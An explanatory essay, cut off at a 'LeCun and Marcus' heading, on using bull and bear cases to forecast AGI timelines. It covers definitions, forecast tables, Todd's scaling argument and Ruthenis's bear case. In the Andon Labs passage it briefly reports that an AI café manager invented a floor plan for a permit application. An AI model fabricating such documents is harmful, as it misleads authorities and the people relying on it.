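# Bull and Bear Cases for Near-Term AGI: How the Method Works and Whether It Improves Forecasts

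## What bull and bear cases are, and what they are asked to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most economically valuable cognitive work about as well as people can. Researchers, companies and forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, and their published dates range from 2027 to the second half of the century. People often handle this disagreement by writing out the strongest argument that AGI will arrive soon (the bull case) and the strongest argument that it will arrive much later or needs ideas nobody has yet found (the bear case), then weighing the two. The names and the layout come from stock-market research, where they have a more exact meaning than in the AGI debate.

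### The format in equity research

A stock analyst who publishes a single target price tells clients nothing about how wrong it might be. In 2007, Morgan Stanley's research department began a worldwide rollout of a format meant to fix this, according to *The Risk-Reward Framework at Morgan Stanley Research*, a teaching case for finance courses. The analyst picks the few uncertainties that matter most for a company, models a small number of scenarios around them, and publishes a bear, a base and a bull valuation.

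Take an invented company that is building a factory. If the factory opens on time and demand grows, the analyst thinks the share will be worth $150. If business carries on much as it is, $110. If the factory is late and a competitor cuts prices, $60. The analyst puts the chances at 25%, 50% and 25%, and the target price is the weighted sum:

0.25 × $150 + 0.50 × $110 + 0.25 × $60 = $37.50 + $55 + $15 = $107.50

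The target is slightly below the base case because the bear case is $50 below the base case and the bull case is only $40 above it. It also depends heavily on the weights. Shifting ten percentage points from the bull case to the bear case lowers the target by $9, to $98.50, even though none of the three valuations changes.

The weight on a scenario is the analyst's personal belief, so nobody can look it up. Morgan Stanley's *Confidence* (2024) separates three meanings of probability: a long-run frequency, a physical tendency such as that of a fair die, and a personal belief, which one can measure by finding out what bets the analyst would accept. The size of each outcome matters as well as its probability, a point Mauboussin and Callahan develop for investments generally in *Probabilities and Payoffs* (2025).

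Investors also use the valuations on their own. In May 2025, Morgan Stanley's strategists had a base case of 6,500 for the S&P 500 in the second quarter of 2026, a bull case of 7,200 and a bear case of 4,900, iTiger reported. The index was then at 5,964, so the bull case implied a gain of 21% and the bear case a loss of 18%. The bank also makes this comparison for individual shares. Its *Vintage Values 2024* (2024) is a list of shares to hold for one year. The selection committee started from more than 50 suggestions and paid particular attention to the skew between bull and bear valuations.

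### What changes when the question is AGI

An equity analyst's bull case is a scenario describing one way the next year or so might go and what the stock would then be worth. The analyst doesn't have to think the scenario is likely. In the AGI debate, a bull case is usually an argument that AGI will arrive early.

BlueDot (2025), an organisation that runs courses on AI, published a typical example. Its case for short timelines has five parts: AI systems keep reaching top scores on benchmarks, they complete longer and longer tasks, automating AI research alone might be enough to produce the remaining capabilities, developers have room to make training runs much larger before 2030, and experts keep moving their forecasts earlier. BlueDot also lists four reasons for doubt. Benchmarks cover what is easy to measure. Tasks that people find easy are often hard for machines. A feedback loop in which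 AI improves AI may run short of computing power or data, and scientific discovery may depend on more than raw intelligence. BlueDot concludes that the evidence is inconclusive. It gives neither side a probability and includes no base case.

BlueDot's reasons can all be true at once, so they can't be weighted like the three factory scenarios in the share example, whose weights can add up to 100% because only one of them can happen. For example, AI systems can be topping the benchmarks while the benchmarks cover only the easy part of the work. A reader can accept every item on both lists and still have no date for AGI. BlueDot does note that many people expect AGI either before 2030 or much later, since developers probably cannot keep scaling up at the present rate after 2030.

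This field does have scenarios in the financial sense. The best known is *AI 2027*, a detailed story of very fast progress by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said on the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a vague account is more likely to be true, but that working through a specific one is valuable even if that particular story is improbable. The story's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. By publication his median had slipped to 2028, though 2027 was still his single most likely year, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Showing that one episode is unlikely therefore doesn't refute anyone's forecast, nor is the story more probable because it is gripping.

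The word "bull" also changes meaning when applied to AGI. A stock-market bull expects good news. In AGI Friday's *Bulls vs Bears*, a newsletter post of February 2025, Daniel Reeves uses the word for people who think that scaling up existing neural networks, perhaps with a few further breakthroughs, will lead to AGI. His bears think progress will stall before human level and that AGI is decades away. Reeves treats the question of whether scaling will lead to AGI as separate from how hard it is to make AI safe, so a bull may expect utopia or catastrophe. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast AI that could replace human AI researchers during 2027, and called for a pause in frontier development for that reason. Gary Marcus, whom Reeves picks as the best representative of the bears, has also favoured a pause, but because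 he worries about companies deploying unreliable AI.

### Neighbouring methods

Several other practices set opposed views side by side. In scenario planning, an organisation writes several stories about the future and checks its plans against each, often without saying how likely any of them is. In devil's advocacy, someone argues against the view a group favours, whether or not they believe the argument. In a debate, two advocates each argue one side and a judge decides between them. In an adversarial collaboration, people who hold opposing views work together to choose tests that could show which of them is wrong.

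With bull and bear cases, one writer normally builds both and then has to arrive at a single forecast. Real projects mix these forms. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, describe a tournament on existential risk that the institute ran in 2022. The 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests), worked through four stages over four months. They had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write rationales that persuaded others.

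### Timelines, medians and calibration

In this debate, a timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which AGI arrives. People usually quote only its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. In late October 2026, the median date for the "first general AI system" on the forecasting platform Metaculus was November 2030, with a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and another quarter after October 2036. The median alone doesn't show that the later of these two dates is more than twice as far from it as the earlier one. Even a bull and a bear whose medians are ten years apart may each give the other's date a reasonable chance.

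A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about 70% of the things they call 70% likely should happen. AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can check calibration on its arrival date. The evidence has to come from smaller questions with nearer deadlines. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had expected the slowest progress, AI experts were closer but still expected too little, and the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. Todd says he also expected too little. His comparison shows that most of these groups erred in the same direction over a short period, but a forecaster can underestimate progress on next year's benchmarks and still be right about AGI in 2045.

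### How far the forecasts differ, and how much of the gap is definition

Some prominent forecasts don't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026*, published on 8 October, with the words "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it. Benaich grades his own predictions every year, and of his previous ten he counted two right, five partly right and three wrong. His rule is that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" doesn't state any.

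Other definitions are more open to interpretation. OpenAI's, as BlueDot quotes it, is "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. In 2025, according to BlueDot, he said it was three to five years away. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis now expects it in two to three years. Counted from the year of each statement, his forecast has narrowed from 2028–2030 to 2028–2029.

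The forecasting groups are more exact, and each has chosen something different to put a date on.

The AI Futures Project uses a series of milestones. AI reaches the "automated coder" milestone when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It reaches the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone when the company would rather do research with its AI systems alone than with a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

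Metaculus has two questions, one about "weakly general" AI and a harder one about the first general AI system. The harder one requires, among other things, that a single system reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges can exchange text, images and audio files with it and try to expose it as a machine. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the question, lists these criteria. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the definition is both too strict and too loose. It requires robotics, which an AI doing remote office work would not need, but leaves out long-running independent work and original scientific insight, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

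The strictest written definition of AGI is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of its standing panel between 20 April and 11 May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel forecast when more than half of its members would agree that such a system existed, rather than when one would exist.

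| Forecast | What it dates | Central estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 (Brendan Halstead's figure) | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
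| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | None |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AGI, by majority view of the panel | 2050 | Arrival before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI, by majority view of the panel | 2047 | Arrival before 2100 |

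Some of the spread clearly comes from differences in how AGI is defined. On Metaculus alone, the forecast for the harder question is a little over three years later than for the easier one. The experts' 2050 median also assumes that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Under that assumption, the quartiles are 2039 and 2065. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though this is rough because the median answers to two questions may not combine this way. Without that assumption, the experts' even-odds date lies between 2050 and 2065.

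But differences in definition probably don't explain most of the widest gap in the table. Top-expert-dominating AI is, if anything, a harder standard of ability than the institute's AGI, yet the AI Futures forecasters gave it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel's answers imply roughly a 20% chance of the institute's AGI by 2039. The institute's cost limit, its demand for a commercial product and the wait for a majority of panelists to agree could plausibly explain a few years of the difference, but probably not twenty. Forecasts also differ widely when the definition is the same. 80,000 Hours reports that superforecasters in 2022, using the Metaculus definition, gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048, whereas the Metaculus crowd of October 2026 gave it 75% by 2036. Some of that difference reflects four years of news, since the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out.

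When a forecast was made now matters a great deal. In October 2025, the median on the harder Metaculus question (Anthony, 2020, *When will the first general AI system be devised*) was June 2033. By a year later, the median had moved more than two and a half years earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks named individuals, who moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and mostly later in 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again.

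In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November he and his colleagues expected the superhuman researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. Their biggest reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI models, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had answered half a year earlier and could not take this estimate into account. Not everyone who read it changed their forecasts as much. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

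*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all its questions, disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. Many of the experts a writer might label "bull" or "bear" therefore give substantial weight to both cases.

Much of the remaining disagreement is over how well benchmark gains reflect progress towards AGI. The institute's experts give a median date of 2030 for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, twenty years before their median for AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can hold long timelines without expecting benchmark scores to rise slowly, if they doubt that the scores track progress towards human-level AI. A bull and a bear of this kind could forecast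 the same benchmark scores for next year and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

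## The bull case for AGI by about 2030, premise by premise

One of the fullest statements of the bull case comes from Todd, in *The Case for AGI by 2030*, an essay of March 2025 that he later recorded with a few additions. Todd asks what has been making AI systems better, how long it can go on, and what the systems could do by about 2028 if it did. Companies train larger base models, teach them to reason, let them work on each question for longer, and connect them to software that gives them tools and a memory. All of this depends on more computing power (compute) and more research. As an argument, his case has four premises:

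1. Compute, money and algorithmic efficiency keep growing quickly for several more years.
2. Measured ability keeps rising with them.
3. The measurements track the work that defines AGI.
4. AI speeds up AI research.

The first three premises could be enough if compute kept growing for long enough. Todd doesn't expect it to, so the fourth has to sustain progress after money, electricity and chips run short. The fourth also offers a shortcut, because Todd thinks AI could do AI research before it can do most remote jobs. The work is entirely virtual, AI researchers understand it better than any other field, and their employers badly want to automate it. To reject the argument, a sceptic therefore has to reject the third premise for AI research as well as for office work in general.

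Todd gives roughly even odds to AI with transformative effects by around 2030 and to a marked slowdown, though his estimate for the first varies from 30% to 80% depending on the day. He calls a probability below 10% clearly overconfident. He most wants to forecast AI that can contribute meaningfully to AI research. He accepts that AI able to do almost all remote work better and more cheaply than people may take longer, so readers who use that stricter definition should expect a later date from the same argument.

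### Premise 1: the inputs keep growing

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given result tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. Researchers combine the two into a measure called effective compute, which has grown about twelvefold a year. Over five years that is a roughly 250,000-fold increase, close to the 300,000-fold increase that Todd says separated GPT-2, which could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, from GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so at that rate a second jump of that size would come in 2028. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, projected that training such a model would cost about $10 billion. Google, Microsoft and Meta each earn several times that in a year.

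Revenue has since grown faster than Todd assumed. When he wrote, frontier models earned a little over $10 billion a year, and that figure was more than tripling annually. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that annual revenue was above $50 billion by July 2026. Over the previous six months, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year. Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to over 70% in a year, so it wasn't achieving this growth by selling at a loss.

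Chip prices support the same conclusion. The cost of a given amount of compute had fallen by about 30% a year for a decade. But between December 2025 and July 2026, the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip designed in 2022, rose by half. The world's supply of AI compute was tripling every year at the time, so demand must have grown even faster.

Todd himself acknowledges limits to scaling. Another tenfold increase beyond the $10 billion model would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the one after that would need trillions. At the rate of chip sales when he wrote, AI chips would use about 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would use 40%. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes all the leading AI chips, could make five times as many by switching the capacity it now uses for phones to AI. Making fifty times as many would require a huge factory-building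 programme.

Wiblin reports that the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. AI companies have expanded much faster, partly by taking production away from phones, games consoles and ordinary computers. By 2030 they will be using so much of the world's output of chips and memory that little will be left to divert. Investors may also lose patience. Technology companies were putting perhaps $600 billion into AI in 2026, and Wiblin estimates that they need about that much revenue every year to earn a good return. OpenAI and Anthropic together were heading for revenue of a little over $200 billion a year by the end of 2026.

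This is a strong reason to expect a slowdown between 2028 and 2032, as Todd does, but not before. He estimates that a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took two and a half years, would take over 14 years if growth fell to 50% a year. That figure is consistent with compute and algorithms together growing by 50% a year. If each grew by 50%, the leap would still take about seven years. On Todd's rough numbers, the chance of AGI arriving in any given year peaks around 2027 and falls to perhaps a tenth of its present level by the mid-2030s. Someone who accepts this part of his argument should move their forecast at least a decade later if AGI hasn't arrived by 2032.

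The premise also depends on politics. *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*, 80,000 Hours' short restatement of the argument, says the trends will continue only if there is no major disruption, such as a war over Taiwan, and no collective decision to slow AI down. A collective slowdown looked remote in March 2025. Wiblin says that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis had all said they wanted the means to carry out a coordinated pause if it became necessary.

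### Premise 2: measured ability rises with the inputs

METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. GPT-2's horizon was a few seconds and GPT-4's was a few minutes. When Todd wrote, the best models' horizon was just under an hour. It had doubled about every seven months over the long run and every four months since 2024.

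Todd projected both rates to the end of 2026. The slower rate gave a task length of six hours, and the faster one gave about a working day. Wiblin reports that by July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, so they had passed both projections five months early.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on about 40 benchmarks from many fields, is a useful check because it doesn't depend on METR's tasks. It rose at a steady rate from 2022 to 2024. Wiblin reads the data as showing that it has risen two to three times as fast since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, though he adds that other ways of analyzing the data show a smaller acceleration.

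These gains also showed up rather suddenly in use. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop". Two months later, after trying newer ones, he described them as a powerful alien tool and said he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Wiblin knows of no breakthrough that explains the change. Models had become less likely to go wrong at each step, until delegating a well-specified job was quicker than doing it. Todd had already calculated how a modest gain in reliability can make a useless agent useful. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task about 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 82% of the time.

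In January 2026, Wiblin worried that the companies were getting much of this progress by letting models run longer on every question, so that AI would soon cost more than the people it replaced. He has since largely dropped that objection. An analysis by Redwood Research found that the cost of a successful AI attempt at METR's tasks has stayed at around 3% of the cost of paying a person, even as the tasks have grown. Models produce far longer chains of reasoning than they used to, but mostly because people give them bigger jobs.

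A harder problem is that METR is running out of tasks. It regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set, so the most-watched measure of AI progress no longer works for the most capable models. The evidence therefore supports the premise well up to the first half of 2026. After that, the claim that horizons still double every four months is largely an assumption. The Epoch index hasn't reached the same limit, but its points don't obviously translate into hours or jobs.

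Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) revises its author's forecast for progress in 2026 from slightly slower than in 2025 to decidedly faster. The largest gains have come on the "easy-to-verify" tasks in the title, which are software tasks where a computer can check whether the work is right.

### What a month-long horizon would mean

Bulls often extend METR's trend to a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours. The calculation is short:

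months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

If the current horizon at 50% success is 12 hours, the bottom of Wiblin's range, it has to grow about 13.9-fold to reach 167 hours, which takes 3.8 doublings. For more reliable work, the horizon at 80% success has to double 5.75 times, assuming it is now 3.1 hours.

| Success rate | Starting horizon | Doublings needed | If it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
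|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 3.8 | 15 months | 27 months |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 5.75 | 23 months | 40 months |

Counted from July 2026, the four dates run from October 2027 to November 2029. The starting horizon matters much less than the doubling time and the required success rate. If the true horizon at 50% success was already 24 hours, each date would be only one doubling time earlier.

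If the trend holds, by those dates a model will complete half, or four-fifths, of the month-long tasks that resemble METR's. That is much less than doing an employee's job, because METR's tasks are clearly specified and the people it times are new to each codebase. Wiblin thinks someone who already knew the software might finish some of the tasks in a tenth of the time. If that were true of all the tasks, matching a month of such a person's work would take another 3.3 doublings, adding 13 or 23 months. The last of the four dates would then move from late 2029 to late 2031.

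By METR's rule of thumb, as Wiblin reports it, models with a 50% success rate at a given task length complete about a third of those tasks every time, a third some of the time and a third never. The rate therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at every task, and retrying helps only with the tasks it sometimes completes. A company that replaced its staff with such a model would have nobody to do the tasks it always fails.

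The AI Futures Project has used horizons more carefully. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes how the group's original model used them to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. Unlike a trend extrapolated by calendar date, a forecast built this way moves later if compute growth slows. Limits on power, chips and money are expected to slow it at about the time the calendar trend reaches a horizon of one month.

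### Premise 3: the measurements track the work that matters

OpenAI's GDPval is closer to ordinary work than METR's tasks are. It uses computer-based assignments from 44 professions, including estate agents and financial advisers, written by people with at least 14 years' experience. When it came out in September 2025, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, Wiblin reports, graders preferred the human's answer over Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The size of the gain is uncertain because people did the original grading and AI did the later grading. But less than a year earlier, AI graders had preferred the human answers, so Wiblin is confident that the models improved a lot.

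Revenue is further evidence, since businesses don't spend tens of billions of dollars on something they find useless. But a tool can be very valuable without being able to replace the person using it.

Todd accepts nearly everything the benchmarks show, but he raises his own objection to the bull case: AI might become superhuman at clearly defined tasks but stay poor at vague ones that take months and depend on a lot of background knowledge. Companies improve models largely by letting them attempt problems many times and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. This works when a computer can quickly check the answer, but it works badly for business strategy, where the results take months to appear and even then nobody can be sure the decision was right. If coding takes up half of a software engineer's time, making only the coding ten times faster turns 100 hours of work into 55, which doesn't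 quite double the engineer's output.

A few experiments have tested AI on this sort of work, and Wiblin collects them:

- In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation, a model gets $500 and a vending machine to run. Models ended with about $1,000 a year ago and now make more like $10,000. The designers think a good human player could make over $60,000.
- In AA-Briefcase, models attempt a month's worth of work in areas such as product management, sorting through thousands of untidy files. Claude Fable 5 did best, and completed everything required in about 3% of tasks.
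- Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way of cooking them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months.

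The two businesses are weak evidence by themselves, since most new cafés run by people fail too. AA-Briefcase is stronger evidence, because the bull case also extrapolates to month-long tasks. Models that can already do a day or two of programming succeeded at 3% of month-long office tasks, which suggests that time horizons in software don't simply carry over to other jobs.

Todd replies that long tasks break down into short ones, such as making a plan and carrying out its first step, so skill at short tasks may carry over to long ones. He also points out that horizons have kept growing, and that longer tasks demand more understanding of context. His reply is reasonable, but it relies on METR's tasks, which are clean. A measurement of whether AI is improving faster at clean or messy work would settle the matter, but according to Wiblin nobody has one. The companies may know how much training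 on code and mathematics improves a model at everything else, but they haven't published it.

The same uncertainty applies to original research. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. This new result makes it hard to argue that AI only repeats what people have written. But mathematics is also the clearest case of work that can be checked, so both sides could have expected the result.

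Epoch AI identifies this premise as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Lifland's median date for AGI was then about 2031, while Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. An AI running a café at a profit would probably narrow their disagreement more than another year of high benchmark scores.

### Premise 4: AI speeds up AI research

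The fourth premise, which matters most once growth in compute slows, relies on a feedback loop. Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers, and their work makes the algorithms twice as efficient. The same chips can now run 20,000. If doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency again, each round of improvement is larger than the last and progress accelerates. If it less than doubles efficiency, the gains shrink each round until the effect fades. 80,000 Hours says that past doublings of investment in AI software research may have more than doubled efficiency. It estimates that AI researchers of near-human quality, running on the compute available by the end of the decade, would be equivalent to making the research workforce 10 to 1,000 times larger.

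Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence from inside a company. Wiblin goes through it:

| Anthropic's measure | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | 80% | Coding is only part of AI research |
| Code shipped per employee | 8 times as much as 18 months earlier | More code is worth less and less |
| Success at harder, open-ended programming tasks | About 75%, up from 10% nine months earlier | Still programming |
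| Better research direction than the human's, where staff thought they had gone wrong | 64% | Anthropic chose cases where people had made mistakes |
| Better research direction than the human's, where staff thought they had chosen well | 20% | AI did the judging |

The two figures on research directions are the most interesting because they concern judgement as well as programming. The 20% is probably the fairer guide to Claude's judgement, and it is far from negligible because it comes from decisions the researchers were happy with.

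A direct test is whether Anthropic's models have been improving faster since its staff began using AI so heavily. At first they seemed to be, because a very large model called Mythos brought about six months of progress in three on the company's own version of the Epoch index. But over the next two months, while staff used Mythos in their research, progress returned to its old rate, which is evidence against a lasting doubling of pace. Wiblin thinks the model's size is a simpler and better explanation. Mythos may have been about five times the size of Anthropic's previous models, and larger models do better. If he is right, similar jumps will follow whenever a company trains a new largest model, with ordinary progress in between.

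He was working from two data points two months apart, and said he would have no right to be shocked if the next release showed progress speeding up again. METR later estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, and the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in November in response. So a speed-up that wasn't visible in July may have appeared since. The premise looks stronger at the end of 2026 than it did mid-year, though much now depends on one estimate about one company.

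Even complete automation might not set off the loop. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and more researchers sharing the same chips will spend more of their time waiting. Wiblin infers from Anthropic's report on Mythos that the company regards compute as a much more important input than staff. Research also gets harder as the easier discoveries run out. One researcher told him that some work that took a year of a machine-learning PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, yet the tools behind such savings have only kept progress roughly constant. Anthropic has grown its research staff from tens to thousands without radically speeding up its results.

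Wiblin concludes that replacing all of Anthropic's staff with AI might double the pace of research or multiply it by 20, and that nobody knows which. If the pace only doubled, and compute growth slowed sharply at about the same time, the two effects could largely cancel out. After weighing the evidence from 2026, he moved his timeline about a year earlier. He would be shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2026, can imagine it in 2027 and finds it plausible in 2028 if present trends continue. He still sees a real chance that it takes until the mid-2030s.

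### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027* is a useful test of bull forecasts because it contains many dated, numerical predictions. One of the first was that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, up from 72%. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey also expected too much, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%.

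An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), is more favourable. It gives the same model 80% in August and reports that another reached 82% on 29 September, which it calls remarkably close to the prediction and only a month late. The two assessments probably use scores from different test set-ups, and whether the prediction looks like a clear miss or a near hit depends on which scores are used. The outside check also found that AI's ability to operate a computer was well above the story's August figure, again about a month late.

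METR's horizon at 80% success did better, growing 1.04 times as fast as a central version of the writers' forecasting model implied. It grew more slowly than a curve they had originally graphed by mistake.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* combines such results by expressing each as a pace, where 1 means exactly as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall figure is about 0.65. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 0.75, but seven of them are about compute, and the writers care more about what AI can do with it. Most of the story's qualitative predictions were on schedule, including that agents in 2025 would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. The story had the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was two months at most.

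*AI 2027* places the rapid progress from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that progress would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and research staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Before any allowance for slower compute growth, events in 2025 were slightly ahead of what the writers expected, even at 65% of the story's pace. The story has a superhuman coder in March 2027, roughly two years after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about three years and arrive in spring 2028. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, the writers actually expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in the story, or around autumn 2028.

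Other bulls have a mixed record. *2025 in AI predictions* collected predictions about 2025 made over the preceding three years and found that most overestimated progress. The forecasts compared in the previous section mostly underestimated it. These findings are compatible because people who publish striking predictions about next year tend to expect AI to be impressive, whereas a survey also reaches people who don't.

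*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Of the essay's eight main predictions, three were on track in mid-2026, and one, that freely available models would fade away, was clearly wrong. The grader left two open and judged the other two too early to call.

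## The bear case and the test for a persistent technical barrier

Todd accepts that progress will slow when money, chips and electricity run short. Many bears go further and argue that today's AI systems lack some ability that AGI needs, and that building larger versions won't supply it. If they are right, compute, revenue and benchmark scores could all keep rising without leading to AGI.

A missing ability is a persistent technical barrier if it meets three conditions:

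1. AGI needs the ability.
2. Current systems fail a named test of it.
3. Growth in compute and data has not supplied it.

To show that models haven't gained an ability as they've grown, a bear needs results from several generations of models on the same test. If every model fails a new test, that shows a gap, but nobody can yet tell how long it will last.

A shortage of inputs differs from a technical barrier. If a model ten times larger could do a job but nobody can afford to train it, more chips would help, and forecasters can estimate when those chips will exist. Slow adoption, such as a hospital taking five years to start using software that already works, delays the effects of AI but not, under most definitions, the arrival of AGI. It is harder to predict when a technical barrier will be removed than when either of these problems will end, because removing it may take a discovery. The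 problems are also easy to confuse. If a firm hasn't replaced any of its accountants with AI, the AI may be incapable of the work, or the firm may not have tried it.

### Ruthenis's bear case

Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, an online essay from March of that year, doesn't predict that AI will stop improving. He predicts that it will improve in ways that don't add up to AGI, and gives several reasons:

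- Larger models predict text better, but this makes less and less difference to how useful they are. He expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and models with 1,000 and 10,000 times GPT-4's compute to continue the pattern.
- Reinforcing successful attempts (reinforcement learning) produces reliable tools only for work that a computer can easily check.
- Models are good at particular tasks rather than whole fields. A person who can do one task can usually do a very similar one, but a model may fail if its training data contained nothing close enough.
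- Long projects drift away from anything in the training data, and models lose track of the goal. Ruthenis thought they were still about as bad at this as GPT-3.5 had been.
- Benchmarks hide these faults. METR's tasks, for example, are much tidier than real work.

Ruthenis expected language models to be widely used tools by the 2030s and nothing more. Someone would then find a different approach that led to AGI, in 5 to 15 years "at a rough guess", or between 2030 and 2040. That is later than AI companies expect, but earlier than 2050, the median expert forecast on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Ruthenis did not mean his forecast to be reassuring, since he thinks that by default everyone will die within a year of the discovery.

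| What Ruthenis expected in March 2025 | How it stood in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI would probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025 | Late: Epoch AI declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026 |
| Software agents break down on complex projects | Mostly wrong for well-specified tasks of up to a day or so |
| Skills from reinforcement learning don't spread to work that is hard to check | Undecided: nobody has published a direct measurement |
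| Reports of AI making discoveries turn out to be misleading | Wrong in mathematics, largely right so far in AI research |
| By the end of 2025, the evidence leaves little room for other views | Wrong: many forecasters moved their dates earlier in 2026 |
| No AGI from language models by the 2030s | Not yet due |

His forecast about larger models is hard to grade. If training compute has grown fourfold a year since GPT-4, the largest models of September 2026 used about 130 times as much as GPT-4 did. That is close to the size he had in mind for GPT-5, although OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra that month. Companies have also changed their training methods since GPT-4, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from size.

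Ruthenis made one explicit exception. If AI "solved" mathematics, he wouldn't know what to expect, and his other predictions might fail. AI hasn't solved mathematics, but it is much closer than when he wrote. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture. By Ruthenis's own standard, someone who found his essay persuasive in 2025 should be less confident in it now.

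### LeCun and Marcus

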